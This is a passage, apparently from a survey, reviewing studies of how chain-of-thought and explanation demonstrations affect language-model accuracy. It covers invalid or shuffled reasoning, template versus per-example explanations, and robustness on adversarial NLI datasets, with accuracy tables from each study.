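A template explanation contains hardly any reasoning, so when it steers a model, most of the effect must come from its form. A chain of thought has both the form of an explanation and actual reasoning. To separate the effects of the two, several research groups damaged the reasoning in demonstrations, one part at a time, and measured how accurate the models remained. Models that already had the necessary skill often needed little more than the form, while those without it also needed the content and sometimes copied the flaws.

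### What the full chain adds

Wei and colleagues wrote chains of thought for eight word problems and compared prompts with and without them. Their hardest test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that mostly take several steps. With the chains, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of text-davinci-002 from 15.6% to 46.9%. The chains did not help on easy problems. On problems with a single operation, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell slightly, from 90.9% to 88.8%, while on a multi-step set called MultiArith it rose from 33.8% to 91.7%.

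Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when the prompt included chains of thought. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, for instance, fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K. The researchers read the small models' outputs and found fluent but illogical chains of thought, which the models wrote because they had picked up the form of the reasoning but couldn't reason correctly.

### Equations, dots and late reasoning

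The researchers then tested three variants of the chain, mostly on LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters. In the first, the demonstrations gave only an equation before the answer. The second replaced each character of the equation with a dot. The third gave the full chain, but after the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | No reasoning | Full chain | Equation only | Dots only | Chain after answer |
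|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 29.5 | 36.7 | 35.1 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| ASDiv (word problems) | 40.1 | 46.6 | 45.9 | 39.4 | 38.6 |
| MAWPS (word problems) | 43.2 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 41.3 | 43.6 |
| Working out dates | 21.5 | 26.8 | – | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 59.5 | 85.8 | – | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| Joining last letters | 5.8 | 77.5 | – | 7.2 | 0.0 |
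| Coin flips | 49.0 | 99.6 | – | 50.7 | 50.2 |

Having the model write dots before its answer tests whether the gains come from extra computation alone. A model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, so a longer response gives it more computation before it has to answer. If that extra computation were enough, the dots would have helped, but they didn't. The comparison is imperfect because the dots matched the length of an equation, which is usually shorter than a full chain, and nobody had trained LaMDA to do anything useful while writing dots. The result still rules out the idea that any filler of that length would have produced the gains.

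Putting the chain after the answer tests whether worked examples help by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access. LaMDA gained little or nothing from this on these tasks, so it needed to write the steps before answering, not just read them in the prompt. That may not hold for every model, since explanations after the answer raised text-davinci-002's score by about nine points on Synth, the set of short questions about invented people.

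Equations alone were nearly as good as the full chain on ASDiv but no use on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think the GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn straight into an equation. In one of their examples, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of table tennis and 25% more in the next 20. With equations only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, which confuses minutes with points, and answered 6, even though the expression happens to equal 9, the right answer. With a full chain, the words between the numbers helped the model decide what to calculate, and it worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5 and reached 9.

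The exact wording mattered less, at least for arithmetic. Two other authors wrote their own chains for the same problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these, compared to 14.3% with the originals. It scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. Accuracy on coin flips varied more, at 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% for the three writers. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two of the authors couldn't write a chain that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

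The last-letter puzzle shows that a model can extend a demonstrated form as well as copy it. The puzzle's chain of thought is a fixed text with blanks, and the demonstrations all used two-word names. PaLM still got 94.8% right on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names. It must have repeated the sentence that gives a word's last letter for each extra word. A template explanation about sentiment has nothing that a model could extend in this way.

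### Invalid steps that still work

The ablations so far removed reasoning or moved it. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, left it in place and made it wrong. They divided a chain into two components. "Bridging objects" are the things a model has to pass through on the way to the answer, such as the numbers and equations in a maths problem or the people in a question about a family. "Language templates" are the words around them. (These have nothing to do with template explanations. They differ from one problem to the next.)

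In one demonstration, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain finds that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39 as well. The researchers wrote invalid chains like this for every demonstration, then tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each combine two or more facts.

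They also damaged valid chains in more specific ways. A chain is relevant if it uses the objects in the question and is about the same things. They removed relevance by replacing Leah's numbers with random ones, or her chocolates with a story about Patricia's hair. A chain is coherent if its steps come in a possible order, and they removed coherence by shuffling the numbers or the phrases.

| Reasoning in the demonstrations | GSM8K (accuracy, %) | Bamboogle (F1) |
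|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Intact | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Objects in the wrong order | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Objects irrelevant | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Wording in the wrong order | 25.8 | 32.1 |
| Wording irrelevant | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Both in the wrong order | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Both irrelevant | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that invalid reasoning keeps 80% to 90% or more of the performance of valid reasoning, depending on the measure. This slightly overstates the effect of invalid reasoning, because it includes what the model could do without any reasoning. Invalid reasoning kept about 73% of the improvement from valid reasoning on GSM8K and 76% on Bamboogle, which is still a surprisingly large share.

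The model's reasoning is more surprising than its scores. After eight demonstrations of invalid reasoning, it wrote chains that looked just like the ones it wrote after valid demonstrations, and when it reached the right answer, the steps were almost always sound. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason during training, and that the demonstrations mainly showed it what kind of output to produce. They also point out that if the task had been to write invalid reasoning, the model would have failed to learn it.

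Irrelevant reasoning did far more harm than invalid reasoning. When both the numbers and the wording were irrelevant, GSM8K accuracy fell below the score for no reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the resulting chains and found that 15 had strayed from the question, often to stock subjects such as cats and dogs. So the model copied the relation between a chain and its question from the demonstrations, even when the two were unrelated.

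How well a model tolerates flawed demonstrations depends on what it already knows. A later version, text-davinci-003, scored 54.5% on GSM8K with valid chains and 51.5% with invalid ones, though irrelevant chains still lowered its score to 16.2%. Corrupting the chains hardly affected Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on chains of thought for both kinds of task. It scored 63.8% with intact chains, 64.5% with completely irrelevant ones and 21.8% with none. For that model, the demonstrations seem to have worked as a signal to start reasoning, and their content made no difference.

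### Mismatched questions, chains and answers

Another test keeps each part of a demonstration sound but breaks the links between the parts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this on text-davinci-002 in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*. With intact demonstrations, the model scored 91.7% on MultiArith. Shuffling the questions, so that each chain and answer followed the wrong problem, reduced the score to 73.8%. Shuffling the chains reduced it to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers reduced it to 17.0%.

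The model scored 33.8% on MultiArith when the demonstrations had no reasoning, so shuffling the answers was worse than leaving out the chains. In the shuffled demonstrations, a chain reaches one number and the next sentence gives another. A model that follows this pattern could reason correctly and then give a different answer. Zhang and colleagues infer that a chain and its answer have to agree, and suggest that the mismatch leads the model to predict answers without any basis.

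The invalid chains in the other study also passed this test, so their success need not conflict with this finding. All eight of the arithmetic chains end on the number that the demonstration then gives as its answer, though in one, about golf balls, that number is wrong. The demonstrations may have worked by teaching the model to answer with whatever its chain had produced.

The result for shuffled questions is harder to reconcile. Shuffling lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith by only 18 points, whereas irrelevant chains took the same model below its baseline on GSM8K. This may be mostly because MultiArith is easier. The shuffled chains were also sensible solutions to other problems in the same prompt, while the irrelevant ones put random numbers into borrowed stories. Neither group tested the other's type of chain.

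Models also appear to copy content when a demonstration resembles the test question. Zhang and colleagues had text-davinci-002 write its own demonstration chains, some of which were wrong. Of 128 questions that the model had failed without demonstrations, it failed 46.9% again when the demonstrations were the most similar questions available, compared with 25.8% when they were random. In one case, the model had to work out how long a chef would take to cook the rest of his potatoes. Three demonstrations about other batches of potatoes wrongly gave the time for the whole batch, and the model made the same mistake. With varied demonstrations, accuracy barely fell even when half of them were wrong.

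### False letters and false sums

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, divided an explanation into a trace of intermediate results and the ordinary sentences that hold it together, which is similar to the division between bridging objects and language templates. Their tests included last letters and coin flips, two tasks that Wang and colleagues had left out because the wording is so uniform. The results are especially useful here because the chains for these tasks are the most like template explanations.

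For the name "Bill Gates", the intact explanation gives the last letters, l and s, and joins them into "ls". The first mask blanks out the letters, and the second blanks out the joining step. A false version gives the letters as y and e and the answer as "ye". Another version uses the explanation from a different example, and the last keeps the letters but drops the sentences. For GSM8K, the first mask hides the result of the first sum, the second hides the sums altogether, and the false version has wrong results, such as 32 + 42 = 62.

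| Explanation in the demonstrations | Letters, davinci | Letters, text-davinci-002 | GSM8K, davinci | GSM8K, text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 16.0 | 7.5 | 26.5 |
| Intact | 59.0 | 100 | 26.0 | 57.5 |
| First mask | 16.0 | 100 | 21.0 | 29.5 |
| Second mask | 49.5 | 100 | 16.0 | 27.5 |
| False values | 53.0 | 99.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |
| Borrowed from another example | 25.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 34.5 |
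| No sentences | 15.0 | 100 | 19.5 | 45.5 |

(Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 test items, so differences of a few points mean little.)

On the letter task, text-davinci-002 used the explanation as a template to fill in. When the demonstrations contained false values, with wrong letters and wrong answers, the model still gave the right ones 99.5% of the time. It could also fill in blanks that every demonstration had left empty. But the template was essential, since without any explanation the model was right only 16.0% of the time.

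On GSM8K, the same model couldn't replace missing or false content so easily. Hiding the results removed nearly all the benefit of the explanations, and with false sums it scored ten points lower than with no explanation. The weaker davinci needed the content even for the letter task, where its score fell from 59.0% to 16.0% when the demonstrations left out the first step. Ye and colleagues conclude that models do follow the explanations they see, while Wang and colleagues stress how little they follow them. But both groups found that a model depends less on the demonstrated steps when it can already do the task.

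False content can also sharply reduce accuracy on a simple task. The older text-davinci-001 scored 100% on coin flips with intact explanations and 52.0% with false ones, about the same as guessing.

A further test shows that models can combine content from different demonstrations. Half of the examples had the first mask and half had the second, so no example showed the whole method for joining letters. Davinci scored 16.0% with the first mask alone, 49.5% with the second alone and 56.5% with the mixture, close to its 59.0% with intact explanations. But a similar mixture for maths, in which some example problems used only addition and others only multiplication, raised text-davinci-002's score by less than two points on problems that needed both.

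Ye and colleagues went on to choose demonstrations that complement each other. Given a test question q and a set T of demonstrations already chosen, their method next picks the candidate e with the highest value of

λ S(q, e) − (1 − λ) max S(e, t), where the maximum is over the demonstrations t in T.

S measures how similar two questions are, and λ sets the balance between staying close to the test question and avoiding repetition. With λ around 0.5 or 0.6, the method raised the GSM8K accuracy of code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 trained on program code, from 64.6% with random demonstrations to 68.2%. Picking only the most similar questions gave 66.7%. These gains can't be credited to the explanations alone, because changing a demonstration also changes its question and answer.

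### Worked examples and stronger models

If demonstrations mainly prompt a capable model to reason, an instruction might work just as well. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that it did for mathematics in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested open instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, as well as Ministral 8B and two older models. The problems came from the full test sets of GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and the few-shot prompts usually added eight worked examples.

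Cheng and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of examples came from showing models how to finish in a way the scoring program could read. Common scoring programs take the last number in a response as the answer, so in one case the program recorded 12 when the model had correctly put 6 in the answer box. Under this scoring, even a demonstration with everything blanked out except "So the answer is" and the place for the number helped. When the team read the answer from the box instead, prompts without examples did as well as or better than prompts with them in most settings.

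Better examples made little difference. Seven ways of selecting them rarely improved on using no examples, and the few gains were mostly around 0.2 percentage points. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally beat the standard examples but only sometimes beat using none. Replacing half the text of the examples with "XXX" usually had little effect, especially on the largest Qwen2.5 model.

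Weaker models still did better with worked examples after the scoring was fixed. Accuracy rose significantly for the smallest Llama 3.2 model (1B) and for the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. It didn't rise for Qwen2.5 1.5B, so recent training seems to matter more than size. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so many worked solutions that they no longer need any in the prompt.

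The claim that strong models tend to ignore the examples goes further than the results behind it. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these were the same questions. The model always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. The examples changed which problems it solved but barely changed how many. A map of the model's attention showed little weight on the examples, but this is weaker evidence than the counts because a small amount of attention can be enough to change an answer.

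### Where demonstrations still help

Results from 2026 qualify this conclusion. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) is broadly consistent with it, since proprietary models, which presumably know more beforehand, gained less from demonstrations than open ones. But *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), which tested prompts with far more than eight worked examples, found that adding examples improved models built for reasoning, while the effect on other models was unstable. Choosing examples by question similarity failed on reasoning tasks, because similar questions can need different procedures. If only the format mattered, a mismatch in procedure should have done no harm.

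Base models, which have had no training in following instructions, remain sensitive to the form of demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer chains in the demonstrations generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, although the effect varied between models. The paper omits demonstrations for harder problems because they can limit how long the model reasons. Length is part of a demonstration's form, and a model may copy it even when the new problem needs longer reasoning.

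The clearest recent benefit of demonstrations comes from a task that the prompt barely describes. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid. The prompt lists the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares, then gives a few pairs, such as lime and fig, in which the second fruit is two squares to the right of the first. The model has to complete a new pair. Earlier work by Lepori and colleagues found that both open and closed models fail at this.

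Matsutani and colleagues put up to 32 complete solved cases before the test case, each with the fruits in different places. Accuracy rose for all three Qwen3 base models they examined most closely and on all five grid shapes. Across the whole study, it rose for nine models from seven families. Because the lime's position in one case doesn't predict its position in the next, the model couldn't just copy an answer and had to take something more general from the examples, such as how the walk and the pairs relate.

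Using a linear probe, the researchers could recover the layout of the test grid from the models' internal signals equally well with no solved cases in the prompt and with 32. But when they erased this information from the signals, the models' predictions suffered more if the prompt contained solved cases. They infer that the models worked out the layout even without solved cases, and that the solved cases made them use it more. They attribute part of the gain to other causes, including shortcuts such as ruling out unlikely fruits.

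Performance also rose on abstract grid puzzles (ARC-AGI), on choosing actions on unfamiliar websites and on finding legal moves in the board game Othello. The models rarely solved a whole ARC-AGI puzzle, so the researchers counted correct squares instead. That result needs some caution, because copying the input already gets more than half of the squares right.

These demonstrations contained answers but no written reasoning, so the results don't contradict the finding that worked solutions no longer help with school maths. They show that examples still matter when a model has to work out what the task is, which it doesn't have to do with GSM8K because the task is stated in plain English in each problem.

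### What a template can borrow

The ambiguous reviews in the template experiment are closer to the fruit grids than to GSM8K, because a review doesn't indicate whether its label depends on mood or punctuation. Results on maths therefore don't show that template explanations would be useless to a current model, which may not need help with reasoning but may still need an indication of which feature decides the label.

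A template can supply that information just by showing the model a form to follow. When text-davinci-002 recognised the source of a review, it could use an ability it already had to fill in a sentence about the source, just as it did to fill in the last letters of a name. The repeated "Therefore, the answer is 1" also keeps the sentence consistent with the label, and the results with shuffled answers suggest that this consistency is essential.

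The result with false letters is also relevant to the negation template, which may have been false in every demonstration. When the examples were false about letters, text-davinci-002 ignored them and wrote what was true. If it had consistently done the same with negation, its true sentences would have led to the wrong digits and a score far below 43.8%, so it wrote true sentences about negation at most some of the time.

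A template can't teach a model a computation that the model is unable to do in one step. "All words from the second sentence also appear in the first sentence" is a conclusion, and a model has to reach it before writing the first word. LaMDA similarly had to work out the whole calculation at once when writing equations for GSM8K. Repeating the sentence sixteen times shows the model what a finished answer looks like but doesn't help it find one.

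A chain with blanks could supply the missing steps and still name the same feature every time. For each word in the second sentence, the model would write whether it appears in the first, and then draw the conclusion. Si and colleagues didn't try this. The last-letter results suggest that it could work for text-davinci-002, whose accuracy rose from 16.0% to 100% when the prompt broke a task into manageable steps. It would be less likely to help a small model, which might write the whole list fluently but get individual words wrong.

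## Do explanations written for each example steer better than a fixed sentence?

An explanation written for one example can point to evidence that a fixed sentence leaves out, but it may identify the intended feature less clearly. No published study appears to have compared the two kinds of explanation on demonstrations that fit two rules. The closest studies measure accuracy or robustness to misleading inputs, not h-accuracy, so they give only indirect evidence about steering.

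### What a specific explanation adds and loses

The earlier free-form explanation, that nobody sits through the credits of a film they disliked, shows how to get from a detail of the text to a verdict, which the template about positive sentiment does not. This could help when a feature is hard to recognise. But the explanation mentions a film as well as the writer's opinion of it, so a model could still conclude that 1 means "film". For the restaurant review, the explanation might mention cold soup, which fits both the sentiment rule and the film rule. Sixteen explanations like these could leave more doubt about the feature than sixteen repetitions of its name.

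How well an explanation written for each example steers the model depends largely on what information its writer has. A person who wants the model to sort by topic can mention the topic in every explanation. A model given only a review and the label 1 has to infer the reason for the label. If it is biased toward sentiment, it will probably explain the label by sentiment and so put its own bias into the prompt. The studies below mostly avoid this problem because their labels are words such as "entailment" or because each question states the task.

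### Explanations from people and models

Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations from different sources on six tasks:

- **ECQA** has multiple-choice questions that need common sense (310 items).
- **e-SNLI** has the sentence pairs with human explanations described earlier (168).
- **SNARKS** asks which of two nearly identical sentences is sarcastic (181).
- **Boolean expressions** asks whether a logical expression is true (250).
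- **Causal judgement** asks how a typical person would answer a question about what caused an event in a short story (190).
- **GSM8K** has school maths problems (250).

They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B, with six demonstrations per few-shot prompt. The demonstrations came from items the model had got wrong without examples. Each model wrote its own three-step explanations, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, wrote a separate set for all four. Human explanations were available for only two tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent with randomly selected demonstrations, averaged over the four models and five runs. "Step by step" means an instruction to reason, with no examples.

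| Task | No examples | Step by step | Labels only | Own explanations | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean expressions | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
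| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

On sarcasm and Boolean expressions, explanations from a separate model raised accuracy by more than 20 points over examples with only labels. But models that reasoned step by step without examples also did far better than models given examples with only labels, so much of the gain may come from writing an explanation before answering. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the best explanations added less than one point.

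The e-SNLI results are the most relevant to templates, since Si and colleagues also used an entailment task. Explanations from o3-mini lowered average accuracy on e-SNLI by almost 12 points, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73.5% to 43.5%. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that they told the models writing the e-SNLI explanations not to hint at the label. The human explanations often reveal the label, and a template always states it. If an explanation doesn't show which label it supports, the prompted model has to work out the connection itself.

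A confusing prompt may have hurt the models' own explanations. As printed, the instruction asks for the answer before the explanation, but the demonstrations give the explanation first.

Dhaini and colleagues also compared prompts with and without explanations, keeping the input-label pairs the same. Adding the model's own explanations lowered accuracy on ECQA (from 80.4% to 76.5%), e-SNLI (73.7% to 71.3%) and SNARKS (61.4% to 55.2%), and made little difference on causal judgement. Accuracy clearly improved only on Boolean expressions (73.2% to 86.9%), where written steps can include part of the calculation.

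In that comparison, the researchers had picked the explanations that scored highest for faithfulness, or how closely an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. They used two measures. One averages three checks, such as whether the model can answer questions about the explanation from its text alone. The other makes the smallest edit to the explanation that should change the answer, then checks whether the answer changes as intended. The two measures disagreed on 50.4% of the explanations. Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off, because the first measure gives a score and the researchers counted roughly the top quarter as faithful.

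Choosing the most faithful explanations improved accuracy by only about one point over choosing at random, whichever measure of faithfulness was used. Choosing the least faithful ones by the second measure lowered accuracy by 4.1 points on average, but only because accuracy collapsed on GSM8K. On the other five tasks, the least faithful explanations scored 2.8 points higher than random ones. Faithfulness, as these measures define it, is therefore a poor predictor of which explanations make useful demonstrations.

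### Explanations in the wrong place

The researchers replaced each explanation with another from the same dataset to test whether an explanation has to belong to its example. They also tried explanations from a different dataset, so a common-sense question might come with a remark about two unrelated sentences. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from prompts with the original explanations.

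| Task | Own, swapped | Human, swapped | GPT-4o-mini, swapped | o3-mini, swapped | From another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | −6.2 | +0.2 | −12.4 | −0.2 | −8.1 |
| e-SNLI | −5.3 | −10.6 | −16.2 | −12.8 | −11.3 |
| SNARKS | +6.3 | – | −3.3 | −6.1 | −10.1 |
| Boolean expressions | −9.8 | – | −18.1 | −7.0 | −9.0 |
| Causal judgement | −5.4 | – | −8.6 | −7.4 | −2.9 |
| GSM8K | −2.2 | – | −2.3 | −4.8 | −3.5 |
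| Average | −3.8 | −5.2 | −10.2 | −6.4 | −7.5 |

Dhaini and colleagues stress that explanations from another dataset always did harm, while swaps within a dataset had mixed effects. With GPT-4o-mini's explanations, however, swaps within the dataset lowered performance more on average than explanations from a different dataset did. This may be because a swapped e-SNLI explanation can support entailment while the label beside it is "contradiction", whereas an explanation from another task is merely irrelevant. Shuffled answers in arithmetic demonstrations probably did so much damage for the same reason.

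On SNARKS, the same demonstrations gave 61.4% without explanations, 79.2% with GPT-4o-mini's explanations and about 76% with the swapped explanations, so having some explanation to imitate produced most of the gain. On e-SNLI, the figures were 73.7%, 74.3% and about 58%, so the swapped explanations were much worse than none.

The failure of swapped explanations is not evidence against templates, because the two differ in content. A template sentence is true of its example, agrees with the label and names the same feature each time, while a swapped explanation need not do any of these. They are similar in form, since both are fluent sentences about the right kind of task and contain no evidence from the example beside them.

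Swapping explanations only between examples with the same label would be more informative. It would leave a template prompt unchanged, because those examples have identical explanations. With specific explanations, it would remove the match with the input but largely keep the match with the label, so any drop in accuracy would show how much the specific evidence had helped.

### Test sets that catch shortcuts

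Steering matters most when a model might take a shortcut. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, tested whether explanations help on "adversarial" datasets, whose items are designed or selected to mislead models that rely on shallow cues. Their method has four steps:

1. Take one example of each label, with an explanation by a person.
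2. Show these to GPT-3.5-turbo and ask it for a concise reason for the label of each of eight new examples.
3. Put the eight examples in a prompt, each with its new explanation and label.
4. Have the model under test write an explanation and a label for the test item.

The demonstrations for ANLI came from its own training set, and those for the other entailment datasets came from e-SNLI. For judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the demonstrations came from QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5-turbo. The last two rows are ordinary test sets, included for comparison.

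| Dataset | What could mislead a model | Labels only | Human explanations | Model-written explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | The second sentence reuses words or phrases from the first | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| ISCS | Individual words suggest the wrong label | 64.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 |
| NaN | Negation applies to only part of a sentence | 70.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| ST | Shared words, negation, added length or misspellings | 62.1 | 65.7 | 73.3 |
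| PICD | The second sentence alone suggests the wrong label | 64.0 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| PISP | Surface patterns usually go with another label | 51.2 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
| ANLI | People wrote the items to fool earlier models | 56.1 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| PAWS | Similar words in a different order change the meaning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| SNLI | (ordinary) | 71.9 | 78.0 | 75.5 |
| QQP | (ordinary) | 81.5 | 76.0 | 79.0 |

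Model-written explanations improved accuracy on all eight adversarial sets, with a gain of 24 points on surface patterns. The average gain across those sets was 10.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and between 3.5 and 8.1 for the other four models (Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B, Vicuna 30B and Llama 2 70B). Human-written explanations were less reliable and lowered the overall average for Zephyr, Vicuna and Llama 2.

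Choosing better examples didn't improve accuracy on the adversarial entailment sets as adding explanations did. The strongest of three selection methods, which retrieved training examples similar to the test item, raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on SNLI from 71.9% to 77.4% but lowered its average on the adversarial sets from 61.4% to 59.5%. With explanations, that average was 69.8%. The source of the demonstrations also mattered less when they included explanations. On the first round of ANLI, accuracy was 9.7 points lower with demonstrations from e-SNLI than with demonstrations from ANLI itself when they had only labels, and 3.5 points lower when they had explanations.

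Word overlap, negation and length were also competing features in the GPT-3 template experiment, so these datasets test some of the same shortcuts. If an item is built so that overlap suggests the wrong label, a model that gets it right has probably not relied on overlap. But a model can also improve because it understands the sentences better, and its remaining mistakes may not follow the cue. The eight demonstrations had meaningful labels, and He and colleagues did not choose the demonstrations to fit both entailment and a shortcut. The gains show greater robustness, which is related to h-accuracy but doesn't measure the same thing.

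### The successful explanations look rather like templates

He et al. found that GPT-3.5-turbo scored lower with mismatched explanations than with labels alone, so the extra text by itself did not cause the gains. They also examined why model-written explanations beat human ones. With human explanations in its prompt, Zephyr tended to copy the test item. Given the sentences "None of them supported her" and "One of them supported her", it pasted them into a formula, writing "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her."

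With model-written explanations in the prompt, Zephyr wrote that the second sentence contradicts the first. The researchers call such explanations more meaningful because they share less wording with the input. But a template explanation about entailment would also share little wording with the input. In their other example, Zephyr wrote "The hypothesis is a direct result of the premise" before giving the label, a sentence that could serve as a template for every entailment pair. In these examples, the explanations that worked better are more like the fixed sentences of Si and colleagues, because they name the relation that decides the label.

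Length mattered too. When GPT-3.5-turbo had no human explanations to imitate, it wrote long ones, and four of the five models did worse with them than with labels alone. Asking for shorter explanations, about 27 tokens on average, raised Mistral's overall average from 46.4% to 56.2%. (Three of the four people who rated a sample of GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations preferred them to the human ones, so how good an explanation seems to a reader doesn't reliably predict how well it works in a prompt.)

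*FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that an explanation written for a specific example can work through its formulaic wording. Zhou et al. fine-tuned GPT-3 to write an explanation supporting each possible label, then trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to choose the label using those explanations. This method reached 84.3% on e-SNLI, compared with 78.6% for the best method without explanations. They graded a sample of the explanations written for the correct label and found that only 45% logically supported it, while 95% contained wording typical of it, such as "not know" for a neutral pair. When they changed the nouns and verbs so that the explanations were unrelated to the sentences, RoBERTa still made the same predictions.

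That model had learned these phrases through training, so the result doesn't show that a prompted model would use them the same way. Another result does fit the idea that most errors arise when the model chooses its sentence, not when it follows that sentence. Given human explanations for the test items, the smaller model got 94.5% right on e-SNLI. On e-HANS, a version of HANS with explanations generated from templates, it got 100% right with the correct explanation and at most 71.9% when GPT-3 wrote it.

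### One explanation for every possible label

A model that writes a single explanation can commit to a wrong answer before it states the label. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, extend the method of He and colleagues to reduce this risk. For each demonstration, GPT-4o writes an explanation for each possible label, including the wrong ones. The demonstration then gives all the explanations, followed by the correct label. For a test item, the model also writes an explanation for each label, then picks the label with the most valid reasoning.

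If r is the explanation for a single label and r₁, …, r_L are explanations for all L labels, the two methods choose

- one explanation: the y that maximises p(y | r, x, D)
- one for each label: the y that maximises p(y | r₁, …, r_L, x, D),

where x is the test input and D stands for the demonstrations. The second method delays the choice until the model has written something in favour of each answer.

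Honda and Oka tested on five of the same adversarial datasets (HANS, NaN, PISP, ST and PAWS) and on each of the three rounds of ANLI. The table averages their accuracy scores over these eight sets and over the two ordinary ones, SNLI and QQP.

| Model | Adversarial: labels only | One explanation | One per label | Ordinary: labels only | One explanation | One per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
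| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 74.5 | 77.2 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 86.4 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.7 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 58.9 | 61.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

One explanation per label gave every model its best adversarial average. The gain over labels alone was 1.9 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3.1 to 6.6 points for the other models. On ordinary data, it did worse than labels alone for four of the five models. The researchers suggest that patterns in the demonstrations are useful when the test data are similar, and that machine-written explanations make the model rely less on those patterns.

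A test of GPT-4o on ANLI casts doubt on whether ordinary explanations, one per example, help newer models. They averaged 68.2% over the three rounds, compared with 68.8% for demonstrations with labels only plus an instruction to think step by step. Demonstrations with one explanation per label averaged 70.9%. An instruction to consider why each label might be correct, without those demonstrations, averaged only 68.5%, and GPT-4o often responded with general step-by-step reasoning instead. The per-label demonstrations helped because they showed the model an unusual form of response, much as template explanations do.

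The method also changed the kind of evidence that GPT-4o used. In a sample from the first round of ANLI, the new version disagreed with the one-explanation version on 42 items. In 24 of these, the one-explanation version answered "neutral", often because the text didn't state something outright, while the new version inferred an answer from details in the text. In three of the seven cases where only the one-explanation version was correct, the new version relied on outside knowledge that the task excludes. A fixed sentence gives a model less room to use evidence that the prompt's writer didn't intend.

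Template explanations would gain little from the same treatment. If the template described a review's final punctuation, the model would write that the review ends with an exclamation mark, then that it ends with a period, and would still have to determine which is true.

### Harmful in training, helpful in a prompt

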